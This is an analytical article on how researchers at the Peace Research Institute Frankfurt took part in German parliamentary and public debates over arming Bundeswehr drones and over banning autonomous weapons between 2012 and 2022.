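# The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt in Germany's debates on armed drones and autonomous weapons

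## PRIF and the German decisions it commented on

The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) is a publicly funded institute that studies the causes of war and the conditions for peace. Arms control is one of its oldest subjects. From 2012 its researchers took part in two German debates about weapons. One was over whether the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, should have drones that carry missiles, and the other was over how Germany should work against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

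The state of Hesse founded PRIF in 1970 as an independent foundation under public law, with a constitution that guarantees academic freedom, according to the Leibniz Association's *Peace Research Institute Frankfurt*. Critics doubted its independence from the start. In *Research for Peace* (2020), PRIF's fiftieth-anniversary account, the former director Harald Müller recalls that the Christian Democrats in Hesse feared a "hotbed of left-wing ideology" and demanded budget cuts, while the East German secret police classed the institute as an agent of imperialism. In the 1980s PRIF turned towards practical politics and advised the foreign, defence and development ministries. In 2009 it joined the Leibniz Association, whose member institutes receive joint funding from the federal government and the states. Its German name was Hessische Stiftung Friedens- und Konfliktforschung until 2023, so older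 German sources call it HSFK.

PRIF's *Facts and Figures* gives a staff of 112 for 2025, up from about 90 in 2019. The institute is funded largely by the governments it advises. In 2025, Hesse's science ministry, which also passes on the federal share, contributed about €7.2 million, the city of Frankfurt €34,000, and project funders another €5.8 million. The state's science minister chairs the board of trustees.

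### The researchers

Niklas Schörnig, a political scientist and economist, spoke for PRIF on drones more than anyone else. He has been a senior research fellow there since 2005, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu, a teaching site on arms control, and so held that post during both the first dispute over armed drones, from 2012 to 2014, and the later one over arming the leased aircraft. He came to the subject after a dissertation on American defence industry policy in the 1990s. In *Robot Warriors*, published two years before the German dispute began, Schörnig (2010) discussed why Western investment in military robots might backfire. He now heads PRIF's research group on emerging disruptive technologies.

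In 2012, Christopher Daase was professor for international organisations at Goethe University Frankfurt and head of the PRIF research department on the same subject. He had held both posts since 2009, according to the university's *Vita*. He became PRIF's deputy director in 2016, according to Normative Orders' *Christopher Daase*, and now leads its department for international security, which includes Schörnig's group. He researches international order, small wars and terrorism rather than military technology, and came to drones as a scholar of security policy in general.

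### How the institute reaches politicians

PRIF can present its research to decision-makers, though it has no vote and no members to mobilise. German law now requires it to declare this work as lobbying. Its entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (the federal parliament), *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 21 people who represent the institute's interests to members of parliament and ministries, including Schörnig and Daase. Their lobbying took the equivalent of 3.9 full-time posts in 2025 and cost between €360,000 and €370,000. PRIF sends its publications and statements to members of parliament and ministry officials, and invites them to events and background talks. The entry does not mention drones, and the only government policy it lists as a target is the guidelines on crisis prevention.

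The most formal route is a committee hearing. On 30 June 2014 the Bundestag's Defence Committee questioned experts for four hours on the legal, strategic and ethical issues that armed drones raise. The invitation, the Bundestag's *Völker-, verfassungsrechtliche sowie sicherheitspolitische und ethische Fragen im Zusammenhang mit unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen* (2014), lists eight individual experts and the soldiers' association. Schörnig represented PRIF. The others included a serving general, the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, an anti-militarist campaigner and three lawyers. One of the lawyers, Thilo Marauhn, appeared as a professor at Giessen; he now also heads PRIF's group on international law. Experts submit written statements before such hearings, and Schörnig's six-page statement is the fullest record of what PRIF told parliament in the first dispute.

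A second route is the Friedensgutachten, the yearly joint report of the German peace research institutes. They have published it since 1987, according to the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Peace report 2025* (2025), and it makes recommendations to the Bundestag and the government. PRIF now issues it with its counterparts in Bonn, Hamburg and Duisburg. Although his work was publicly funded, Schörnig wrote a chapter for the 2013 edition on the dangers of buying armed drones, at a time when the defence ministry wanted to buy them.

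In 2025 the institute also put out 81 blog posts, 29 policy briefs and short papers, and 401 interviews, opinion pieces and articles in the media. The blog started in 2018, too late for the dispute of 2012 to 2014 but in time for the later argument over arming the drones that Germany leased. During the earlier dispute, newspapers and other people's publications mattered more. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Green party, commissioned an article from Schörnig arguing that Germany needed a drone debate, and reprinted it in its collection *High-Tech-Kriege* (2013), which also contained a resolution by the Green members of parliament.

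PRIF also has ties to the defence ministry and the Foreign Office. Its director, Nicole Deitelhoff, joined a defence ministry advisory council in 2018, according to a curriculum vitae published by Goethe University Frankfurt (2021), but that council deals with leadership and civic education in the Bundeswehr, not procurement. The Foreign Office's work is closer to PRIF's core subject. In 2025 it gave the institute more than €720,000, chiefly for scientific and technical research on arms control meant to produce recommendations for the ministry. Because the Foreign Office negotiates on autonomous weapons and the defence ministry buys drones, PRIF's closest official partner had more say in the debate on autonomous weapons than in the one on armed drones.

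### Who decides on a weapon

The defence ministry chooses a weapon and negotiates the contract, but the Bundestag's Budget Committee must approve any contract worth €25 million or more before the ministry can sign it. According to the business site Xpert.Digital, the defence ministry sends its case to the finance ministry, which draws up a proposal for the members of parliament. The Defence Committee, to which Schörnig spoke, can examine a project and hold hearings on it, but the Budget Committee controls the money.

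The committee can also attach binding conditions. In February 2026 it released €540 million for loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area and destroy themselves by striking their target. According to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, the committee capped purchases from each of the two manufacturers at €1 billion and required the ministry to seek its approval before spending more.

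Parliament went further with the Heron TP, a large Israeli drone that can carry weapons, by separating the decision to lease it from the decision to arm it. Germany leased it unarmed. When a soldier asked in 2020 how soon the armed version would be ready, the defence ministry (BMVg) replied that the contract covered only an unarmed variant. If the Bundestag decided to arm it, the ministry would still have to buy the weapons, have them certified and train the crews. A 2005 law also requires the Bundestag to approve each foreign deployment, including its task and area, so an armed drone would need a separate mandate before it could fly over Mali.

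Before German parties govern together, they sign a coalition agreement, a programme that binds them politically but not legally. According to a Bundestag paper that quotes the agreement, the coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) that took office in 2013 promised to carefully examine all the related legal, strategic and ethical questions before acquiring drones capable of carrying weapons. In 2018 the same parties agreed that the Bundestag would decide separately whether to arm such drones, after a detailed assessment.

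The effect of such a clause depends on what one coalition partner will do when the other ignores it. The SPD (2021), in the final report of a working group on armed drones, complained that the defence ministry had blocked the promised debate for years and held its first discussion event only in May 2020. This is one side's account of the dispute. But unlike critics outside the government, the SPD could withhold votes that its coalition partner needed.

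### One patrol, three aircraft

Much of the German debate was about who or what decides to shoot when, for example, a Bundeswehr patrol in Mali comes under fire from a row of houses while a Heron TP drone circles overhead.

If the Heron TP is a reconnaissance drone, its crew sits in a ground station and watches the houses on a screen. They can tell the patrol where the gunmen are and how many there seem to be, but they cannot shoot. The soldiers on the ground return fire, or their commander calls for a jet or helicopter if one is near enough to help.

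If the drone is armed, the crew has the same picture and radio, plus a missile under the wing. Someone in the chain of command judges that the people in the third house are attackers, not a family sheltering from the shooting, and gives the order, and the crew fires. The missile may steer itself to the point the crew has marked, but a human has chosen this target at this moment.

In the third version the aircraft is an autonomous weapon. Its software compares the sensor data with a stored description of a target, classifies the figures in the third house as attackers and launches the missile without anyone approving the attack. People have decided much beforehand, such as where the aircraft may fly and what counts as a target, but without seeing this house. This version is a thought experiment, and the Heron TP that Germany leased is not an autonomous weapon.

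The decision to fire separates the second case from the third. As Schörnig (2014) told the Defence Committee in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, the drones of 2014 already flew along programmed waypoints and took off and landed automatically. Humans still gave the order to use weapons. Some cases fall in between. A computer might propose the target and leave the operator a few seconds to object, or the operator might approve everything the computer proposes. For such cases, diplomats and campaigners have proposed a standard of "meaningful human control", which requires a human to have real influence over each use of force, though how much influence counts as real is open to dispute. The term "loitering munition" describes how the drone attacks and leaves open whether an operator or software picks its target.

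### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Bundestag can decide on armed drones alone because the decision concerns German equipment. Autonomous weapons concern many states at once, and since 2014 states have discussed them mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty from 1980. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons, are in separate protocols, which states negotiate and join one at a time. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, and states agreed on it before any army had used such lasers in war. It is the usual model for preventive arms control, which limits a weapon before anyone has built it or before it has spread.

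CCW member states met in Geneva in May 2014 for their first talks on autonomous weapons. According to Schörnig, no state there spoke in favour of developing such weapons for use against people. By 2021, the SPD group noted, about 30 states had proposed a legally binding protocol to ban them. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a protocol that nearly all the others want, and a German coalition can therefore promise only to work for a ban.

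### From 2012 to 2022

The outline of events comes largely from *The Latecomer*, a commentary Lydia Wachs wrote for the British defence institute RUSI at the end of 2020.

- 2012: Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière calls for the purchase of armed drones.
- Late 2013: The new coalition agreement promises an examination before any purchase, and a German effort to outlaw autonomous weapons.
- Summer 2014: The Defence Committee holds its hearing on 30 June. On 2 July de Maizière's successor, Ursula von der Leyen, presents her plans for drones that can carry weapons, as the Bundestag's *Planungen des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung zum Einsatz waffenfähiger bzw. bewaffneter Drohnen* (2014) records.
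- 2018: The Bundestag approves the lease of five Heron TPs for nine years, without weapons.
- December 2020: The SPD puts off the decision to arm them.
- April 2022: Under a new coalition, the Budget Committee approves the money for the weapons.

The two days between the hearing and the minister's announcement suggest that the experts had little chance to change her mind.

Germany formally treated armed drones and autonomous weapons as separate questions. The *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung* from the Max-Planck-Institut für ausländisches öffentliches Recht und Völkerrecht advised the Bundestag on drones under human control and left out automatic weapons as a different subject. Opponents of the purchase rejected that division, as did Schörnig. They feared that a country that bought remotely controlled armed drones would sooner or later want autonomous ones. The SPD's working group thought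 Germany could have the first without the second, and was willing to consider armed drones for the Bundeswehr if the country categorically rejected fully automated ones. The decision about a handful of leased aircraft therefore came to depend on whether remotely controlled armed drones lead to autonomous weapons.

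## The first dispute over armed drones, 2012 to 2014

In August 2012 Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière announced that the Bundeswehr wanted armed drones. It planned to lease some until 2015, then buy its own, and from 2020 fly a European model developed with Britain and France. De Maizière was unmoved by the moral objections. He said that a drone was basically an aircraft without a pilot, that "ethically, a weapon is always to be regarded as neutral", and that what mattered was who used it, when and how.

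De Maizière spoke when he did partly because journalists were pressing the government about a critical television report. Schörnig recalled in his chapter for the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the programme Panorama had broadcast the report, called "Armament without debate", only days earlier. De Maizière chose to defend the purchase openly, although he had not yet decided to make it. His remark about neutrality gave the debate an ethical slant that it still had more than a year later.

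### Whether weapons are neutral

Daase (2012) replied on 28 August, in *Die Drohnen des Herrn de Maizière*, that people call weapons neutral whenever they want to justify a new one. But states have judged some weapons worse than others. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which Daase misdates to 1863, they outlawed explosive shells under 400 grams so that armies could not use them against individual soldiers. In 1899 they banned poison and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and in 1925 they banned chemical and biological weapons.

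Daase's main example was the atomic bomb. In the 1950s Henry Kissinger argued that nuclear weapons were morally unobjectionable if armies used them in measured doses, like ordinary weapons. The academic and public debate rejected this view, Kissinger changed his mind, and a taboo developed against the bomb. Daase granted that nuclear weapons may be different because of people's beliefs about them and not because of their nature, but they are still not considered neutral today.

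This refutes the minister's general claim. It does not put armed drones in the same class as poison gas, and Daase did not say that it did. He thought there might be good reasons to use drones, as well as strong reasons not to. He worried about responsibility, because the growing chain of human, technical and computer-aided decisions made it harder to trace an act of war back to what any one soldier intended. He also worried that war was turning from a contest into force that one side applies without fear of retaliation.

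The point about responsibility fits the drones of 2012 less well than later ones. If a Bundeswehr crew fires on a house in Mali, an officer has given the order, and an inquiry can identify that officer. The political scientist Herfried Münkler answered the complaint about one-sidedness in the Böll Foundation's collection. He argued that it came from the ethics of knighthood and that medieval knights had made the same complaint about archers. Münkler saw distance as an advantage, because an operator who is in no danger can fly another loop to make sure that the people below are fighters and not a wedding party.

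Schörnig joined the debate on 21 March 2013 with *Vom Ende her denken! Woran es der deutschen Drohnendebatte mangelt* (2013), whose opening words mean "think from the end". He conceded much of the minister's case about existing drones. The law of war requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids disproportionate harm to civilians, as SWP (2013), a Berlin institute that advises the government, explained that spring. Schörnig thought drones were certainly no less accurate than other weapons and could therefore be used lawfully in an armed conflict. Most European international lawyers, however, considered American strikes on suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia illegal. Schörnig did not expect Germany to carry out such strikes, but he wanted the government to rule them out explicitly.

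He objected that nobody was debating what would happen once opponents had drones as well, or once the machines decided for themselves. He expected the ethical argument about current drones to fade, because soldiers had once despised snipers and long-range artillery too and had got used to both. He concluded that anyone who hastily backed armed drones now was leading Germany into dangers it could not foresee.

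Both articles appeared on the Sicherheitspolitik-Blog, which Goethe University hosted, rather than on a PRIF site. In the comments under Schörnig's article, a campaign against military drones complained that he had not mentioned its appeal, which it said made all the same points. More than 130 groups had signed the appeal by then.

### The coalition's promise to examine

The government put off its decision in April 2013, although de Maizière still considered the drones necessary, according to a Bundestag paper of that year. After the autumn election, the new coalition promised a careful examination before any purchase. In *Wen schützen Kampfdrohnen?*, Reuter called the coalition agreement evasive on this point. The parties categorically rejected killings that break international law and said they would work to bring armed drones into arms control agreements, but they did not say whether Germany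 should have any.

Christoph Marischka (2014), in *Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung*, doubted even Germany's rejection of illegal killings. Marischka belonged to an anti-militarist group in Tübingen and represented the drone campaign at the Defence Committee's hearing in June 2014. He pointed out that German agencies passed on the mobile phone data of terrorism suspects and that Germany took part in joint lists of people to capture or kill. His objection bears on whether to trust German governments with armed drones. Schörnig had decided to trust them, but remarked that this might be giving them too much credit.

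### The arguments for buying

In his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2014) for the same hearing, Schörnig went through the reasons that supporters gave for the purchase.

He took the protection of soldiers most seriously. He argued that a democracy owes a high degree of protection to the citizens it sends into danger, whether they are soldiers, police officers or firefighters. But he denied that protection overrides every other consideration. If military superiority always protects one's own troops, the need to protect them can justify any weapon, so parliament still has to weigh the benefits against the dangers.

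In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, Hellmut Königshaus (2014) gave the committee a much more concrete version of the argument. As parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces he heard soldiers' complaints, and many who had served in Afghanistan told him that numerous German operations would have been impossible without cover from allied armed drones. He argued that an unarmed drone can spot an ambush but has to leave the airspace before a jet or artillery can respond, so the troops lose their picture of the situation just when they need it. By the time help arrives, children may have walked into the target area. An armed drone can stay and fire at once, or keep watching and hold its fire.

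Schörnig's warning about a limitless argument does not answer Königshaus's point about the delay. Marcel Dickow of SWP came closer in his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2014). Supporters praised the drone for allowing hours of observation, but they also wanted it because it could switch to a new target immediately when a patrol came under fire. The crew would not have watched that target for hours and would have to decide quickly on limited information. Dickow also knew of no evidence that the constant presence of armed drones deters insurgents. Even so, Königshaus's point stands, and it remained the best reason for buying armed drones.

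Schörnig found almost no public evidence that drones are cheaper. A Reaper, the American model then under discussion, did cost less to buy than a fighter jet, but it could do only a fraction of a jet's work and could fly only where nobody was likely to shoot it down. A drone able to replace jets more widely might cost more than a jet.

The same weakness undercut the argument that Germany needed armed drones for alliance defence. The Predator, the Reaper and the Heron TP were practically unusable in contested airspace, and any enemy that attacked Germany or NATO would presumably have air defences. Supporters could still point to missions like the one in Afghanistan, but that mission was ending. In his Böll Foundation chapter, Schörnig had already asked where the ministry expected to send ground troops who would need such cover.

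### How many of the dead were civilians

Supporters also said that drones were more precise and would therefore kill fewer civilians. Schörnig found this plausible in theory but unproven in practice. The Long War Journal, which he described as conservative, estimated that civilians made up about 5.7% of those killed in American strikes in Pakistan since 2006. The British Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimates for 2004 to 2014 ranged from 11% to 41%.

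The British range is so wide because the Bureau published a low and a high estimate both for civilian deaths and for all deaths. Dividing the lowest civilian figure by the highest total gives the smallest share, and dividing the highest civilian figure by the lowest total gives the largest. Schörnig's statement explains the method without printing the numbers. His chapter of 2013, however, gives the Bureau's civilian estimates at that time as 407 and 926, out of roughly 3,000 dead. If those figures had changed little by June 2014, his percentages imply totals of about 2,260 and 3,700, and the possible combinations look like this:

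| | About 2,260 dead in all | About 3,700 dead in all |
|---|---|---|
| 407 civilians | 18% | 11% |
| 926 civilians | 41% | 25% |

Pairing the low estimate of civilian deaths with the low estimate of total deaths, and the high with the high, narrows the civilian share to between 18% and 25%. The extremes are still possible, because people disagreed about both who counted as a civilian and how many had died. But 41% would be correct only if nearly every disputed victim was a civilian and the total toll was as low as the lowest estimate. Schörnig's 2013 article used a figure of about one in four, which is easier to defend. Even the lowest share these estimates allow is about twice the American figure, though the two counts cover slightly different years.

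These percentages don't show whether drones are more or less precise than jets, because there is no comparable figure for jets. They also come from targeted killings, in which the crew can follow someone for days and choose when to strike. Schörnig pointed out that these are the best conditions a drone can have, and that nobody knew how much of the advantage would remain in a firefight. Dickow added that a precise missile only hits what the crew aims at, whether or not that person is a lawful target.

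### Spread, instability and the threshold for force

Schörnig thought the debate had paid too little attention to how armed drones would affect security in Germany and worldwide. He began with the rapid spread of drones of all kinds. An American government report of 2012 counted 76 states with military drones, and by the summer of 2013 the American analyst Peter Singer put the number at 87, though some of the increase may reflect differences in how the two sources counted. Most of these drones were unarmed. Dickow, using a stricter standard, found only three countries with large armed drones that demonstrably worked: the United States, Israel and Britain. Armed drones were therefore still rare, which made forecasts of their spread less certain but also meant that limits could still be useful.

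Schörnig expected that armed drones in heavily armed regions would make governments more nervous and speed up any fighting. With no pilot to lose, a state might more readily try secret operations or a strike on an enemy's leadership. Governments might also come to believe that wars could be quick, with few losses of their own, and so use force sooner.

Schörnig's chapter gave the example of Libya. In 2011 the White House declined to ask Congress to approve the American operation there, arguing that it was not legally a war because high-flying aircraft and drones exposed hardly any Americans to danger. Schörnig acknowledged that this could not happen in Germany, where the Bundestag has to approve deployments. Königshaus relied on the same safeguard and saw no inclination among German politicians or officers to use force lightly. He also rejected the idea that distant crews are careless. Doctors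 at an American military hospital had told him that drone crews suffer particularly badly because they watch what happens to their victims. Bretterblog's *Die Drückeberger vom Dienst* reported post-traumatic stress and burnout in one in three American drone pilots. This is evidence that crews are not indifferent, but it has little bearing on how governments decide to go to war.

Dickow was more worried about the limits of a mission that parliament had already approved. He imagined gunmen who attack a patrol in one village and flee in a civilian convoy towards a city that the fighting has not reached. A jet would arrive too late, but an armed drone could follow them until the traffic thinned out. The officer in charge would then have a few moments to fire before they disappeared into the city, and no time to check whether anyone had got in or out of the cars. The Bundestag's mandate would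 not prevent this, because each decision could seem reasonable to the people making it.

### The slippery slope

Schörnig called armed drones the first step onto a slippery slope that leads "almost inevitably" to lethal autonomous weapons unless politicians intervene.

1. With no pilot on board, engineers can build aircraft that make turns no human body could stand and that are harder for radar to find.
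2. These qualities are practically irrelevant for protecting a patrol. They matter in air combat, in attacks on air defences and in wars between states.
3. In such fights, decisions sometimes have to fall within fractions of a second.
4. The control signal takes about one to two seconds to pass between the ground station and the aircraft, so a distant operator reacts too late.
5. An air force that wants to get everything out of the aircraft must therefore let its computer decide, in the end even about firing at people.
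6. Armed forces will want that advantage, and promises to keep a human in charge will not hold.

Dickow thought the delay over a satellite link could reach several seconds. That is a technical claim, and so is the conclusion that nobody can win a dogfight by remote control under those conditions. Together they show only that an air force would have to give up human control if it wanted uncrewed aircraft for dogfights. The claim that states will want such aircraft, and will give up human control to get them, is a forecast about how states will behave.

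Schörnig based that forecast on the history of arms races. The Pentagon and the German defence ministry both promised that a human would always make the final decision. In his 2013 article he predicted that governments would probably abandon such promises as soon as rumours spread that another country was seeking an advantage through autonomy. His chapter cited the European test drone nEUROn as evidence that industry was already moving towards autonomy. Its manufacturer wanted it to carry out ground attacks based on finding targets "in autonomous modes". Schörnig took this to mean an attack without human intervention, but the quoted words refer to the search for targets and do not specify who gives the order to fire.

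By Schörnig's own account, the features that make remote control hopeless are irrelevant to protecting patrols, which was the Bundeswehr's stated reason for wanting drones. His argument therefore has a gap in the case that matters most for Germany. A two-second delay hardly matters to a crew whose drone has been circling over a row of houses for an hour, and buying a slow drone for that job does not technically commit anyone to an autonomous fighter.

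Dickow described another route that avoids this difficulty. A drone collects more video than people can watch, so software sorts it, picks out people and vehicles and suggests what to do. The officer still confirms every shot, but cannot tell in the moment how the software reached its suggestion or what it left out. This can happen even with a slow drone over a village, without any air combat. Dickow also expected Germany's allies to press for compatible equipment, which would push the Bundeswehr in the same direction even if the Bundestag disliked it. Königshaus, who wanted the drones, did not discuss autonomy in his statement.

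### What PRIF and the others recommended

Schörnig did not expect countries that already had armed drones, or were working hard on them, to give them up. Complete bans on weapons already in use had rarely succeeded. He suggested stricter export rules under existing agreements, more openness, and limits on drones' range or payload. States could also bind themselves to use armed drones only to protect their own troops. He saw no sign of any of this internationally, and wanted Germany to lead on these limits and, in Geneva, on autonomous weapons.

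He wrote that Germany should do this regardless of whether it decided to buy armed drones itself. He never asked the committee to reject the purchase outright. A member of parliament could have supported all his proposals and still voted for the purchase, and a promise to use armed drones only to protect troops even makes sense only for a country that has them. This made his advice easier to accept, but of little help to anyone who wanted to stop the purchase.

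A year earlier PRIF had put its name to a stronger demand. The *Friedensgutachten 2013*, whose editors included Bruno Schoch of PRIF, again called for a ban on combat drones under international law. Schörnig's chapter took its title from Wilhelm Busch's *Max und Moritz*: "But woe, woe, woe, when I look at the end!" BICC, the Bonn institute that led that year's edition, published an English extract in *Combat drones are not planes* (2013). The editors admitted that limiting future weapons in advance had rarely worked, but they pointed to the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which armies had used for decades before most states banned them. Those treaties show that Schörnig's pessimism about existing weapons was not always justified, although the United States, Russia and China, the countries that mattered most for drones, never joined them.

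Supporters of the purchase saw no need for a new treaty. The Christian Democrat member of parliament Roderich Kiesewetter argued in *Kampfdrohnen für die Bundeswehr?* (2013) that existing law already covered drones fully and adequately. Schörnig had said much the same about current drones in lawful use, and the editors reported that most legal experts considered combat drones lawful in armed conflicts. Schörnig and the editors disagreed with Kiesewetter about what would follow.

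The editors presented their report in Berlin on 4 June 2013 and discussed it with ministry planning staff, with working groups of the Greens, the SPD and the Left party, and with SPD chairman Sigmar Gabriel. Six months later the SPD was in government, and the coalition agreement adopted the goal of arms control for armed drones but not the ban.

At the 2014 hearing, others gave the committee clearer advice than Schörnig did. Königshaus recommended buying armed drones. Dickow advised against arming drones at all, because he thought nobody could stop the trend towards autonomy once they carried weapons. Marischka opposed even unarmed military drones. He predicted that as soon as German soldiers died and someone said an armed drone would have saved them, politicians would hardly be able to refuse armed drones. He therefore wanted parliament to signal its opposition immediately.

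Schörnig had asked the committee to treat the hearing as a continuation of the debate, not its end. Von der Leyen had already set out her plans in an interview with the Süddeutsche Zeitung before she presented them to the Bundestag on 2 July. According to a later Bundestag paper, the Bundeswehr was to get drones that could carry weapons and arm them if the need arose. Her plan settled whether to buy the drones, which the coalition had promised to examine first, and left the decision on arming them for later.

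## The decision to arm the Heron TP, 2018 to 2022

Von der Leyen's 2014 plan left open when the Bundeswehr's new drones would get weapons. The question came up again in 2017 with the Heron TP. The SPD did not want to buy ammunition for it, and the coalition parties took the item off the agenda, according to *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020), a set of slides from Forum DL21, a group on the SPD's left.

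The 2018 coalition agreement left arming to a separate vote and required a prior assessment under international law, constitutional law and ethics. The parties also categorically rejected killings that break international law, "including by drones". After parliamentary approval and a legal dispute, Germany leased the five aircraft through Airbus for nine years as a stopgap until a European model, the Eurodrone, was ready. FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a journal critical of military technology, put the cost at more than €1 billion. A binding resolution barred the ministry from arming the drones until parliament lifted it.

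The ministry had chosen the Heron TP largely because it could carry weapons with a small explosive charge, according to the BMVg's *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020). Germany was paying for the aircraft before parliament had approved arming it.

### The debate of 2020

The ministry opened the promised debate on 11 May 2020 with an event in Berlin. A second event, for members of parliament, followed on 26 May, along with several live chats. The series cost about €150,000, according to *Kosten und Nutzen der „Drohnendebatte“* (2020), the government's answer to questions from the Left party. The Left's members called the debate an alibi. They complained that the ministry had kept the weapons themselves out of the discussion and had not invited former American drone pilots who warn against them. The government replied that the debate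 had shown the full range of opinion in society.

*Bald auch bewaffnete Drohnen für die Bundeswehr?*, a 2020 press release from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, describes the guests on 11 May as experts on defence and armaments, international lawyers and church representatives. Neither the ministry's report nor the government's answer names them, so it is unclear whether anyone from PRIF took part.

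The ministry sent its report to the Bundestag on 3 July and urged parliament to arm the drones. Its best evidence was an attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 31 August 2019. The crew of an unarmed Heron 1, the older German drone, watched the Taliban set up a rocket position. The Taliban fired eight rockets, and four landed in the German camp. Nobody was hurt, because the crew had warned the soldiers. The ministry argued that an armed drone could have attacked the launchers at once.

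Königshaus had made this argument in 2014 from soldiers' accounts, and now the ministry could give a date and a place. But the case also shows how much an unarmed drone can do. In a live chat, someone asked whether other armed forces had protected their troops from unguided rockets in this way. The ministry answered that drones would spot the preparations for firing, and that this was probably daily practice elsewhere too. Unarmed drones can also spot such preparations. Anja Dahlmann (SWP, 2020) wrote that five aircraft were too few to protect all the Bundeswehr's convoys and camps.

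At the Defence Committee's hearing on 5 October, the head of the soldiers' association, André Wüstner, said that drone crews were "condemned to be observers" when their comrades came under attack. The lawyer Christian Marxsen told the Bundestag that the law neither required nor forbade arming the drones. He argued that the state has to protect its soldiers, but that they have no right to a particular piece of equipment, least of all a weapon that infringes other people's rights.

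After the hearing, the SPD's defence specialists signalled their consent, and the ministry seemed to have its majority. Party members objected, and Forum DL21 (2020) pointed out that the party executive had decided otherwise in 2013. On 31 October the Berlin SPD adopted Zimmermann and Budweg's (2020) motion *Militärische Drohnen einschränken*, which rejected armed drones in principle and called for an international ban on their use.

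In December the SPD refused to approve the purchase, although the ministry had prepared the contract. The party's co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin, and that the Bundestag had not debated the matter enough. According to DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020), this baffled both supporters and opponents, since the arguments had been around for years. The SPD had also just approved a defence budget with millions for the Eurodrone, which was to carry weapons.

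### PRIF's part in the debate

PRIF is much less visible in this dispute than in the first one. The Friedensgutachten's *Zwischen Cyberfrieden und Cyberkrieg* (2020) remarked that Germany had leased drones capable of carrying weapons and was helping to develop a European one, but had neither broadly discussed arming them nor made a decision in principle. The remark takes up two sentences in a chapter mainly about cyberspace, and only one of the chapter's 11 authors, Simone Wisotzki, worked at PRIF. They were still consulting sources on 5 May 2020, six days before the ministry's first event, so their criticism does not cover the debate that followed.

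In a textbook chapter in *Unmanned Systems*, Schörnig (2019) discussed military robotics as a challenge for arms control. But little comment from him or his colleagues on arming the Heron TP is known from 2018 to 2022. Some interviews may have been missed, and background talks with politicians leave no public record. Other people took up the arguments he had made in 2014, and supporters of arming the drone responded to them.

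### Civilian deaths

Schörnig had called the greater precision of drones plausible but unproven. *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte* (Franke and Scheidt 2020), a paper from the Bundeswehr's strategic institute, examined why civilians die in drone strikes and also found the data poor. Ulrike Franke went further in *Internationale Politik* (2021), arguing that drone strikes can be more precise than strikes by crewed aircraft if the armed forces check their data, prepare well and have clear political orders to avoid civilian deaths. She stressed that this does not happen automatically. She wrote that the public should argue about the German rules but also needed some trust in parliament and the Bundeswehr.

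On this view, Schörnig's point about the evidence holds, but the outcome depends on how an army uses the drone. The ministry argued similarly that other countries' practice was no basis for judging German operations, and it set out its own rules. Except in self-defence, a senior officer would normally have to approve each strike after consulting a legal adviser, and the decision would move to a higher level as civilian harm became more likely. If there were signs of civilian casualties, soldiers would investigate on the ground as soon as it was safe.

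Citing Schörnig, the anti-militarist group IMI (2019) also objected that armed forces increasingly use bigger bombs against important targets to be sure of killing them, which cancels out the gain in precision. The ministry's preference for small warheads partly answers this objection, but not that of the lawyer Andreas Schüller. Schüller (2020) argued in *Werkzeuge für den Völkerrechtsbruch* that the German government held views on the use of force that courts and many scholars considered unlawful. If so, careful rules would not prevent unlawful strikes, because the government's lawyers would approve them.

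Critics could cite records of other countries' drone strikes, although the counts of civilian deaths were disputed. The ministry had no German record to cite, because the Bundeswehr had never fired a missile from a drone. Its claim that German strikes would spare civilians was therefore a prediction, although detailed rules made it more credible.

### The threshold for using force

The ministry's report responded to the fear that crews far from danger would fire too readily. It noted that German crews would normally sit in the area of deployment, near the soldiers they support, and that pilots had said in the debate that they were well aware of the gravity of what they did. Schörnig had worried instead that governments might believe in quick wars with few losses. The report addressed that concern only through the rule that the Bundestag must approve deployments.

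Marxsen told the committee that armed drones might draw Germany into more conflicts. Germany preferred to send trainers, reconnaissance and logistics to joint missions, and DW plausibly suggested that allies might ask Germany for more once it had armed drones. The SPD working group later asked whether troops with an armed escort would take greater risks and end up no safer. Nobody had German evidence on either point.

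In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan used armed drones on a large scale in its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. The SPD's parliamentary leader, Rolf Mützenich, cited the war when the party refused its consent, according to Neue Entspannungspolitik's *US-Wissenschaftler fordern Rüstungskontrollabkommen gegen bewaffnete Drohnen*. The war fitted Schörnig's warning about heavily armed regions and made his concern about the spread of armed drones look less speculative. By 2021 the SPD group counted about 40 states with armed drones. But the war does not show that Azerbaijan would have kept the peace without drones, and it is weak evidence about Germany, where parliament has to approve a deployment first.

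### From remote control to autonomy

The ministry insisted that the Heron TP had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, and its description of the planned procedure supports this. If gunmen attacked a patrol in Mali, the drone crew would report to a command post in the area, where staff would see the same video. An officer there would check the rules of engagement and approve the strike, and the commander on the ground would normally call for the shot. A legal adviser could follow the decision, and national representatives could veto it. The people involved could abort the strike at any time.

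Schörnig had already accepted in 2014 that humans controlled drones like the Heron TP, and his slippery slope argument was about the aircraft that would come next. The ministry replied by promising that humans would always decide, but he had predicted that governments would break such promises under pressure. Dahlmann considered arming the Heron TP fairly unproblematic in itself, but thought it might be a first step towards autonomous weapons. Christian Alwardt of IFSH wanted Germany to settle the limits on autonomy before arming any drones.

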